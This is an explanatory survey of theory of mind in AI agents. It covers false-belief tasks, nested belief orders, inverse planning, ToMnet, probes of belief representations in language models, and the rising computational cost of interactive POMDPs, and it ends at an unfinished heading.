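# Theory of mind in AI agents and the computational limits on modelling others

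## What does it mean for an agent to have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to represent an agent's goals, beliefs and knowledge and use them to predict what it will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a chimpanzee, a robot or a trading program. People rely on theory of mind all day, mostly without noticing. In an example from OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the 1970s. AI researchers took it up because a program that has to act among people or other programs does better if it can anticipate what they will do.

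The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined it as attributing mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) keeps the same core idea of making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable mental states.

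Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah short videotapes of a human actor who could not reach some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that she had attributed to the actor a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to reach them), but they granted that she might instead have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, or imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do there. In a later test, she picked good outcomes for her favourite trainer in all eight trials, but for a man she showed no affection for in only two of eight. This suggests that she was not only imagining herself in the cage, but it does not show whether she represented anyone's beliefs.

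### Why the test needs a false belief

An animal or a program can predict others quite well without representing any mental state. *Chimpanzee minds*, a paper on ape cognition, describes a chimpanzee that has often seen pursed lips and bristling hair. The chimpanzee can form the category "threat display", learn that a charge tends to follow, and get out of the way without representing anger or intention.

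The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others saw the difficulty as soon as the chimpanzee paper appeared. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give the example of someone who knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches another person search for food. The observer will expect that person to look in the basket. The prediction is correct, but the observer may have based it only on where the chocolate is. To find out whether the observer represents the other person's belief, an experimenter needs a case in which that belief is false, so that predictions based on the belief differ from predictions based on the chocolate's actual location.

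In 1983, the psychologists Wimmer and Perner designed a test of whether children can recognise that someone else has a false belief. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified it into the Sally-Anne task, now the standard version. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers according to Sally's belief points to the basket, while one who answers according to the marble's real location points to the box. Two control questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at first, identify children who missed the move or forgot the original location.

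All 61 children in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was. Results also varied greatly with age in Wimmer and Perner's original version. According to PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a catalogue entry on the trait, no three-year-old answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine.

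Researchers dispute how much the task proves. Bloom and German argue that failing it is weak evidence that a child lacks a theory of mind, because the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Bloom and German do consider a pass informative. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) casts some doubt on even that. It describes a simpler system that tracks what others have perceived and believe, within limits, without representing beliefs as such, and argues that this system would be enough for many false-belief tasks.

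Researchers have the same doubt about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean giving the answers that people give, or reaching them by the computation that people use. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can return the right product without multiplying. The difference matters for an agent with limited resources, because a table needs an entry for every situation and fails when one is missing. A procedure that works out what Sally saw also works with new rooms and boxes, but the agent has to run it each time.

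### Goals, beliefs and knowledge

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. Predicting what an agent will do usually requires considering both. Rakoczy (2022) describes the prototypical theory of mind as the ability to work out how others might rationally act on their desires in light of their beliefs. Sally looks in the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there. If she wanted to avoid the marble, the same belief would keep her away from the basket.

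Knowledge differs from belief in that nobody can know something false. It also requires more than true belief, since a lucky guesser can be right without knowing. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowledge before belief* that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. They interpret the evidence as showing that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and that children attribute knowledge before belief. However, OECS reports that children in North America and Europe typically understand that people can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone can be ignorant, whereas children in China, Japan and Singapore learn these in the reverse order. Both groups learn about false belief later.

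False belief is plausibly harder to represent than ignorance. An observer can represent that Sally does not know where the marble is by recording only that she was out of the room. But to represent that she thinks it is in the basket, the observer has to store a second version of the room, keep it separate from the true one, and use the false version to predict what she will do.

### Orders of theory of mind

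Other agents may also have a theory of mind, so a model of another agent may contain a model of oneself. The order of theory of mind is the number of these nested models. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) gives the usual definition, in which zero-order reasoning concerns facts about the world and reasoning at each higher order models reasoning at the order below.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and have run out of milk. Each passes a shop on the way home, and neither can phone the other. They need exactly one carton, so Ana wants to buy milk only if Ben will not.

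| Order | What Ana thinks | What she expects of Ben | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The milk has run out. | Nothing; she leaves him out of account. | Buys milk |
| First | Ben believes there is milk. | He will not buy any. | Buys milk |
| Second | Ben thinks that I believe there is milk. | He will buy some, because he expects her not to. | Does not buy |
| Third | Ben thinks that I think that he believes there is milk. | He will not buy any, because he expects her to. | Buys milk |

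Ana's own thinking does not count as a layer. A first-order model attributes only beliefs about the world, and beliefs about beliefs begin at the second order. Each added layer can reverse the right action, so further reasoning does not simply refine the earlier answer. Ana and Ben come home with two cartons if they both reason at the first order, and with none if they both reason at the second.

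Designers of artificial agents often define the orders of theory of mind by how an agent decides rather than by which beliefs it attributes to others. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-order agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. A first-order agent assumes a zero-order partner, predicts that partner's action, and picks the action that goes best with it. An agent of order *k* does the same but assumes a partner of order *k* − 1. This scheme is closely related to level-*k* reasoning in game theory. Mu and colleagues stop at the second order, partly because studies suggest that people seldom go further. *Logic in the Lab* cites experiments in which both adults and children had trouble applying even second-order theory of mind in games. For sentences such as "Harry doubts that Mary knows that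 John thinks he will win", Premack and Woodruff put the point of discomfort a little higher, at about four steps.

### Self-models, other-models and limited resources

Other-modelling means building and using a representation of another agent's goals, beliefs or policy (the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation). Self-modelling means doing the same for one's own knowledge, policy or future actions. Premack and Woodruff's definition covered both, but most later research concerned other people's minds.

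*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game that shows how modelling others differs from modelling oneself. The player is in a room with a teammate and usually one or more opponents. Objects move between containers while characters leave and return, and at the end one character has to name what a certain container holds. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Beforehand, the player may tell someone the contents or ask someone about them, each for a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty. If the teammate has to answer and was outside when the contents changed, the player should tell the teammate. If an opponent is in that position, the player should pass or lie. These choices require a model of someone else's beliefs and goals. If the player has to answer and left the room while the teammate stayed, it needs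 to model its own ignorance to recognise that its information may be out of date and that it should ask.

Modelling others takes resources, and real agents have bounded computation, meaning limited memory, time or processing for each decision. Memory can run short because an agent may need to store a separate version of the world for each other agent, plus versions for what that agent thinks the others think. Time is short when a driver has a second to guess what an oncoming car will do. An agent built on a neural network also has a fixed capacity, meaning a fixed number of adjustable connections, and may have to use the same connections for perception, planning and modelling others. Limited observations are a shortage of data rather than processing, so more computation doesn't make up for them; an agent that has seen a partner act only twice cannot tell a habit from an accident.

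Language models make it easy to vary one of these limits. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token (a word or part of a word) without any written intermediate steps. A reasoning trace is text that the model writes for itself before it answers or acts, in which it can record who saw what.

### Conjectures, best responses and equilibrium

A model of another agent is useful when it changes what one does, and game theory has terms for describing this. A conjecture is an agent's probabilistic belief about what another agent will do. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a conjecture. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

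The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. Two players, Ana and Ben, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first number is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ana believes that Ben will cooperate with probability *p*. If she cooperates, her expected payoff is 3*p*. If she defects, it is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is always positive. The same holds for Ben, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and receive 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each receive if they cooperated.

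In a single round, Ana gains nothing from a better model of Ben, because her best response is the same for every conjecture. A better model can help when they play repeatedly, because Ben may reward cooperation and punish defection. Ana's conjecture then has to cover how he will react to what she does in the current round.

In other games, an agent's best choice depends entirely on its conjecture about its partner, even in a single round. Mu and colleagues use a game in which two agents each pick option A or B and receive 5 points apiece if their picks differ, and nothing if they match. An agent that believes its partner will pick A with probability *p* expects to earn 5(1 − *p*) from A and 5*p* from B, so A is better when *p* is below one half and B is better when it is above. The agents always score in two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the options, and the payoffs are the same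 in both, so they are no basis for choosing between them.

A short conversation would settle the matter, but the agents in that game cannot have one. They act without explicit communication: agents may observe each other's actions but exchange no messages. In one version of the game each agent sees only its partner's previous choice, and in another it sees a running count of all the partner's choices so far. Past actions can still give a great deal away, and an agent may even act in a certain way so that its partner will notice. It cannot ask a question, make a promise or propose a plan. (Ackerman's game, with its asking and telling, falls outside this condition.)

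Artificial agents in this position raise three questions. How does an agent build a model of another agent from what it can observe? Does that model compete with the agent's model of itself for memory and processing? How do the limits on modelling affect cooperation and conflict between agents that cannot talk to each other?

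## How can an agent infer another's goals and beliefs from what it does?

An observer can see what another agent does and the situation it is in, but not its goals or beliefs. To infer them, the observer needs an assumption about how goals and beliefs lead to actions. A programmer can write that assumption down, a neural network can learn it from recorded behaviour, or the observer can suppose that others choose as it would. More recently, researchers have had language models write a new assumption for each situation.

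An agent can make some predictions about another agent without inferring its goals or beliefs. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, a player counts how often the other player has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out that learning a model from scratch can take many observations, which an agent may not have time to collect.

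### Choosing among known types

An observer can learn faster if it starts with a list of the kinds of agent it might meet. Each entry is a type, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. An expert can write the types by hand, or the observer can keep them from earlier encounters. The observer gives each type a starting probability, called a prior. After every action it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the probability that type gave the action, then rescaling the results to add up to one. It can then predict the next action by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, and choose a best response.

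Suppose Ana and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and Ana assumes Ben is one of two types: a reciprocator, who copies her previous move with probability 0.9, or a defector, who defects with probability 0.9 whatever she does. She starts with even odds and always cooperates. Each time Ben cooperates in reply, the odds that he is a reciprocator are multiplied by nine, so after two such replies they are 81 to 1.

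A third type might cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever Ana does. As long as she cooperates, this type and the reciprocator cooperate with the same probability, so she can't tell them apart however many rounds she plays. She could defect once to see whether Ben retaliates, but a reciprocator would probably defect in return, which would hurt her. Albrecht and Stone describe planning methods that value an action partly for what it would reveal and also account for its effect on the other agent.

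The method is weakest when the true type is missing from the list. Suppose Ana has only the first two types, and Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting. Her odds keep alternating between 9 to 1 and even, although Ben is perfectly predictable. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Having a similar type on the list may be enough. In one grid game that Albrecht and Stone review, an agent did well against unlisted types as long as the list held sufficiently similar ones. They also report that the choice of prior can have a lasting effect on an agent's payoffs.

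### Inverse planning

If each type stands for a goal, a planning program can work out what an agent with that goal would do, even in a place where no one has observed it, so nobody has to write the behaviour by hand. Inverse planning reverses this calculation to infer the goal from the behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed it as an account of how people understand one another's actions.

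The observer needs a description of the environment, a list of possible goals with priors, and the actions seen so far. For each goal *g*, it calculates the value *V*(*a*, *g*) of every available action *a*. In a maze, this value depends on how much walking remains after the step. The observer then assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks the best action. The softmax rule makes this precise:

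P(*a* | *g*) = exp(β × *V*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(β × *V*(*a*′, *g*))

The sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. The number β sets how reliably the agent follows its goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(*g* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *g*) × P(*g*)

A walker in a corridor is equally likely to have its goal at the left end or the right end. It steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. An observer sees it take two steps to the left. The probability of those steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the goal is on the left and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is on the right. The odds for the left-hand goal are now 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

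That answer depends heavily on β. Doubling β raises the probability of a step towards the goal from 0.8 to about 0.94, and the same two steps then give odds of 256 to 1. An observer who overestimates how reliable the walker is will become confident too early.

Real behaviour also includes detours. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. They built a version of the model for each explanation and compared the three with the judgements of 16 people, who watched animated figures move through mazes and rated where each was heading. In this first experiment, the version in which goals can change fitted best. However, the more often goals may change, the less an observer can learn from earlier steps, and in the extreme case only the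 last step is informative.

People also drew conclusions from what a figure did not do. When the figure walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, they thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached by a shorter route through the gap.

### Adding beliefs

The 2009 models assume that the agent sees the whole environment, so its beliefs are always true. They would therefore predict that Sally goes to the box. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption. In its main example, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and believed a Mexican truck was behind the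 building, although none appears in the scene.

To reach that conclusion, an observer has to consider the goal *g* and the belief *b* together:

P(*g*, *b* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*)

The full model also includes what the student could see from each spot and how that should have changed his beliefs. An observer can therefore estimate an agent's beliefs either from what it saw or from what it did.

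The corridor shows what this adds. Put a café at one end and a bookshop at the other. The walker wants either coffee or a book, and the observer does not know which shop the walker believes is where. If all four combinations are equally likely at first, two steps to the left give:

| Walker wants | Walker believes the café is | Probability of two steps left | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
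| Coffee | On the left | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Coffee | On the right | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A book | On the left | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A book | On the right | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The observer has learned that the walker expects to find what it wants on the left, but the odds between coffee and a book are still even. Other evidence about the walker's belief would help. If the observer were 90% sure that the walker believes the café is on the left, perhaps because the walker passed it that morning, the odds after the two steps would be 5.8 to 1 for coffee, compared with 16 to 1 when only the goal was in doubt.

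The number of hypotheses also grows quickly. Three shops can occupy three places in six ways, which makes 18 combinations with three possible goals. If the walker may believe each shop to be open or closed, there are 144. Beliefs can come in degrees too, and the observer must work out a plan for each hypothesis before scoring it. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues used 24 possible worlds, and their model made a plan for each one and for each belief the agent might have started with. They note that exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. They also suggest a procedure that needs less computation and that people might use, which is to estimate the goal while holding the beliefs fixed, then the beliefs while holding the goal fixed.

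Across 73 food-truck scenarios, the model's estimates of what the student wanted correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings, and its estimates of what he believed correlated at 0.78. For a version that assumed the student's beliefs were true, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. But a simple formula based on the direction of movement, with weights fitted to the ratings, matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did (0.77). The second experiment supports full inverse planning more strongly. People had to infer the location of food carts that only the agent could see, and the full model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula.

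These figures measure agreement with human observers. They do not show how often such inferences are correct, because the animated student had no goals of his own. They also exclude five of the original 78 scenarios, in which the student's path did not fit a rational agent. Real agents do not always act rationally either. The softmax rule treats departures from the best action as random, so an observer who relies on it can mistake a fixed habit or a consistent bias for a goal.

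### Learning to predict agents from past behaviour

Inverse planning leaves a programmer to specify how agents move, what they can see and what they might want. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to have a neural network learn all of this by watching. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts:

- The character net reads an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes and condenses it into a list of numbers that describes what this agent is like.
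- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with that description.
- The prediction net combines both with the current situation and predicts the next action, the object the agent will end up taking, and the places it will visit.

Because the network trains on many agents, its weights capture what they have in common, while the character description captures what is specific to one agent. Most of the computation happens during training, so the network can then assess a new agent quickly, without making a plan for every hypothesis.

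Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne task in a small grid maze, where agents could see only the squares around them. An agent would see the object it preferred, then walk away to reach a first target. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent tended to head back to where the object had been. ToMnet was given a view of the entire maze, including the swap, and still predicted this, even when its training had contained no swaps. With a mixed population of agents, it also inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see.

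ToMnet's predictions became gradually less sensitive to a swap as its distance grew, rather than changing sharply at the edge of the agent's view. A network could produce that pattern by learning that distant events matter less, without separately representing what the agent believes, so the result is weaker evidence of belief attribution than it may seem. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version that explicitly predicted agents' beliefs, but they had to give it the agents' actual beliefs during training. They doubted that this would scale, because real observers rarely have such information and nobody can predict another agent's beliefs about everything.

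ToMnet also predicted best when new agents resembled those it was trained on. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for large amounts of data as a limitation. Among later extensions, *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design to teams, so that a single network can predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers.

ToMnet also makes it hard to tell which of its numbers represent goals and which represent beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each its own part of the network. Its simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as food outlets or classrooms, and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network receives ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent ones, and the current walk so far. From these it estimates how much the pedestrian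 likes each place and whether they believe it is open. The main clue to a false belief is that the pedestrian has stopped going to a place they used to visit. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the current walk, so a researcher can change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

An observer that listed every combination of open and closed places would have to consider 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible sets of beliefs. The network avoids this by producing one probability per place. Halfway through a walk, it named the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for an inverse-planning method that used a correct model of how the simulated pedestrians moved. By the end of the walk, inverse planning had more movement to apply that model to and was far ahead, at 93% to the network's 56%.

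The network handled desires much better than beliefs. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a strong preference for another category of place, the predicted probability of going to that category rose by about 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Removing the belief part changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than a point. The network also missed many false beliefs or detected them where there were none. Its F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error, was 33% on the places that pedestrians believed to be closed. One reason is that false beliefs were rare in the simulation, with at most five closed places per pedestrian. Detection improved when there were more of them.

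Like the version of ToMnet that reports beliefs, this network was trained with the true mental states as labels. No such labels exist for real people, so Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect signs, such as a traveller changing route only after a disruption is announced.

### Using one's own policy as the model

An agent that already knows how to act has a model of at least one agent, itself. It can use that model to infer another agent's goal by working out what its own goal would be if it had acted the same way. Premack and Woodruff considered a version of this idea in 1978, when they wondered whether the chimpanzee Sarah simply imagined herself in the actor's place.

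Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced a method called Self Other-Modelling in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's policy is a neural network that takes in the situation, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other agent's goal, and produces a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess to make the other agent's last action more probable, usually ten times per step, and uses the result to choose its own next move.

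The researchers tested this in three small games without communication. In the first, two partners each had a secret colour. Both gained from collecting coins of either partner's colour and lost from collecting coins of a third colour. Agents that used Self Other-Modelling collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the third colour. The three comparison agents collected the two in equal numbers. Two of them could predict the partner's next action about half the time, but this did not give them a usable idea of the partner's goal.

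In the second game, two agents competed for the ingredients of different recipes, and Self Other-Modelling won 75–80% of the time against the comparison agents. Across all three games, it settled on the correct goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. More computation brought diminishing gains in the coin game, where raising the number of adjustments per step from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, but raising it from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. The method needs no extra parameters for the other agent, though training takes longer.

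The method needs the other agent to be similar to the one modelling it, as results from the third game hint. In that game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through it to a goal. An agent could recognise what its partner was doing only after it had learned both roles itself, and the method's lead over the alternatives was smaller than in the other games. Raileanu and colleagues left partners with different abilities, rewards or strategies to future work.

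Some of ToMnet's agents explored mazes by always following the wall on one side. An observer that takes the shortest route to its own goals, and assumes others do the same, would misread such an agent. It would infer that the agent was heading for whatever object happened to lie ahead along the wall. The mistake is systematic, so watching for longer may not correct it. A list of possible agent types could include wall-followers, and a network such as ToMnet can discover them. Self Other-Modelling, as Raileanu and colleagues built it, can change its guess about the other agent's goal but not about how that agent pursues it.

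### Language models that write hypotheses and agent programs

Language models encode broad knowledge of what people want and how they behave. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, sort 19 methods into two groups: prompting a language model to reason about minds, and building an explicit model that a program can use to draw inferences. Several recent systems use a language model to build the explicit model.

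*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is closest to choosing among types, but its list is not fixed in advance. A language model reads a record of the game so far and writes guesses about the other players' strategies in plain English. In a game based on rock, paper, scissors, it might guess that the opponent keeps playing rock. The system uses each guess to predict what the other player will do, raises a guess's score when its prediction is right, and has the model revise its guesses when none does well. It outperformed earlier language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents on a range of competitive and cooperative games. Because it can add to its list, it could in principle identify that Ben alternates, but only if the language model generates that hypothesis. Each round of guessing also takes more calls to the model.

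*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates inverse planning for situations described in text. A language model proposes which mental states matter, for example a goal and a belief about one container. It also lists their possible values and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or considers earlier events in the story. It adds these only when needed because the number of hypotheses grows quickly. The accuracy of the resulting probabilities depends on the language model's estimates.

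*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that takes a written description of a situation and a series of images. A language model that can also process images first writes a small program stating which objects exist and what each action does. It then describes the agent, including its possible goals and what it can see, and converts the images into a sequence of states, from which the system works out the actions. Finally, a conventional inverse-planning program uses a softmax rule and Bayes' rule to calculate the agent's probable goals, beliefs or costs.

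Part of the test used mazes in which a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach a gem. Ying and colleagues kept the images the same but changed the written rules, so that a door might need two keys, or a key of a different colour. A hand-built model would need new code for each rule. LIRAS wrote its own code, and its answers matched human judgements more closely than those of the language models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3. The explicit calculation also mattered, because the language model did significantly worse when the researchers gave it the same programs but asked it to estimate the answers itself. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the gap may be different today.

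Errors can enter before any reasoning about minds begins. Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM on their scenes, using a model's descriptions of the images. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that the inferences based on them were unreliable. For LIRAS, they had the model read the images one grid square at a time and gave it the grid size and the available actions. They also had it rewrite its program until the program ran, but a program that runs can still contain wrong rules. Because LIRAS uses inverse planning, it also assumes that agents are approximately rational.

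### What do language models represent internally?

A language model can also answer a question about Sally without anyone building an explicit model around it. To find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to her belief, researchers often use a probe. This is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

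Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave language models short stories in which a character does or does not notice a change. Linear probes could decode from the models' activations whether a statement was true from the character's point of view, and whether it was true from the point of view of someone who knew the whole story. The "self" in the title refers to this second point of view, not to self-modelling.

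A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it to answer. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the belief. If every character with a false belief appears in a sentence containing "does not notice", a probe could score perfectly by detecting that phrase. Testing it on stories with different wording helps to rule this out. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be there in a more complicated form.

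To find out whether the network uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations along directions their probes had identified, the models' performance on belief questions changed markedly. This suggests that the representations affect the answers, although such a shift may also alter other things, such as a general preference for one kind of answer.

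Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and traced the steps by which a model arrives at its answer. They used simple stories about two characters and two containers: one character might fill a bottle with beer while the other fills a cup with coffee. By copying selected activations from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as they predicted, they identified a procedure in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters:

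1. As the model reads the story, it tags each character, object and drink according to the order in which they appear.
2. It stores the tags for the character and the object together with the tag for the drink.
3. When a question names a character and an object, it looks back for the place where their tags occur together and retrieves the drink's tag.
4. It uses that tag to look back again and fetch the word itself, such as "beer".

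If the story states that one character can see the other, the model creates another tag linking the two. It uses this link to add the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs.

This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers predicted the effect of each change in advance. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the model's method looks more like a computation than a lookup table of memorised answers, since the same steps work for different names, containers and drinks. But the stories were short, followed a fixed pattern and stated outright who could see what. The model did not have to infer a belief from someone's movements, as people do when they watch the student walk past the Korean food truck, and it may handle that task differently.

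## Why does the cost rise when the other agent is modelling back?

An observer needs only one model of a walker to predict the walker's path if the walker ignores other people. But if the two are about to meet in a narrow corridor, the walker may also be trying to predict the observer. The observer's model of the walker then has to include the walker's model of the observer, which may include another model of the walker, and so on, with no natural stopping point.

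Each layer also takes more work than storing one more belief, because it adds a decision problem for Ana to solve. To predict whether Ben will buy milk, she has to work out his best choice given what he expects of her. To know what he expects, she has to work out her own best choice as he would see it.

### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) turned this into a planning method, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard description of one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. It specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent may observe and the rewards it receives. The agent keeps a probability for every state, updates them after each action and observation, and uses them to choose its actions.

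Their example is a game with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose Ana has one move left and believes with probability *p* that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door earns her 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) points on average, which is better than losing 1 point by listening only if *p* is above 0.9. If she started with even odds, one growl from the left raises *p* to 0.85, which is too low, but two raise it to about 0.97, which is enough.

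Now Ben joins the game. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If Ben opened a door between Ana's two growls, the first growl no longer helps her locate the tiger. She may hear his door creak, but she sometimes mishears. An ordinary POMDP can include Ben only as noise, for instance as someone who opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn. Ana would then never learn that he is cautious, or work out that he has probably heard two growls and is about to act.

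In an interactive POMDP, each state combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as a fixed probability for each action. It can also consist of goals and beliefs, along with the assumption that the agent chooses the best action in light of them, and those beliefs can include beliefs about Ana. After each turn, Ana updates her own beliefs in four steps:

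1. For each model of Ben, she works out what he would have done.
2. She predicts how his action and hers changed the position of the tiger.
3. For each thing Ben might then have heard, she works out his new beliefs.
4. She adjusts the probability of every combination according to how well it fits what she heard herself.

Step 3 requires computation that a single-agent problem does not, because Ana has to consider observations she did not make and the conclusions Ben would draw from them. If Ben is modelling her, his update includes the same four steps.

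Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem finite by building the models from the bottom up. The levels work like the orders of theory of mind that Mu and colleagues use. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as noise, and an agent at any higher level has beliefs about which model from the level below describes the other agent. A program first solves the level-0 models, which are ordinary POMDPs, to predict how each would act. Those predictions turn the level-1 models into ordinary POMDPs too, so the program can solve them and repeat the process at each higher level.

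No finite level of nested modelling is enough against every opponent. To be optimal against all of them, an agent would have to model opponents that fully model it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case.

### Counting the models

If an agent considers *M* models at each level, solving a level-*l* problem means solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs. With one other agent and five candidate types, there are 5 models at depth one, 25 at depth two and 125 at depth three.

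The number of models grows faster when there are more agents. Suppose Ana faces Ben, Carla and Dan and considers five types for each, so she needs 15 models. Each modelled agent also faces three others, including Ana, so it needs 15 models of its own.

| Depth | One other agent | Three other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 125 | 3,375 |

A fourth layer would bring the last figure to 50,625. These figures apply when a program solves every branch separately. If Ben and Dan have the same model of Carla, a program can solve it once and use the answer twice. But Ben and Dan have usually seen different things, so their models of Carla are likely to differ.

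The number of models also grows during play. In the tiger game, Ben may hear a growl from either side, along with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, which makes six possible observations per turn. Ana doesn't know which of them he made, so one model of Ben becomes six after one turn, 36 after two and 216 after three. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, identify this growth as the main reason such problems are hard and consider exact solutions infeasible for all but simple ones. Adding agents also increases the memory needed to describe the problem, because the tables of transitions, observations and rewards grow exponentially with the number of agents, according to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015). The paper cites an earlier method that found good solutions for five agents in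 total without relying on special structure in the problem.

### Level-*k* reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

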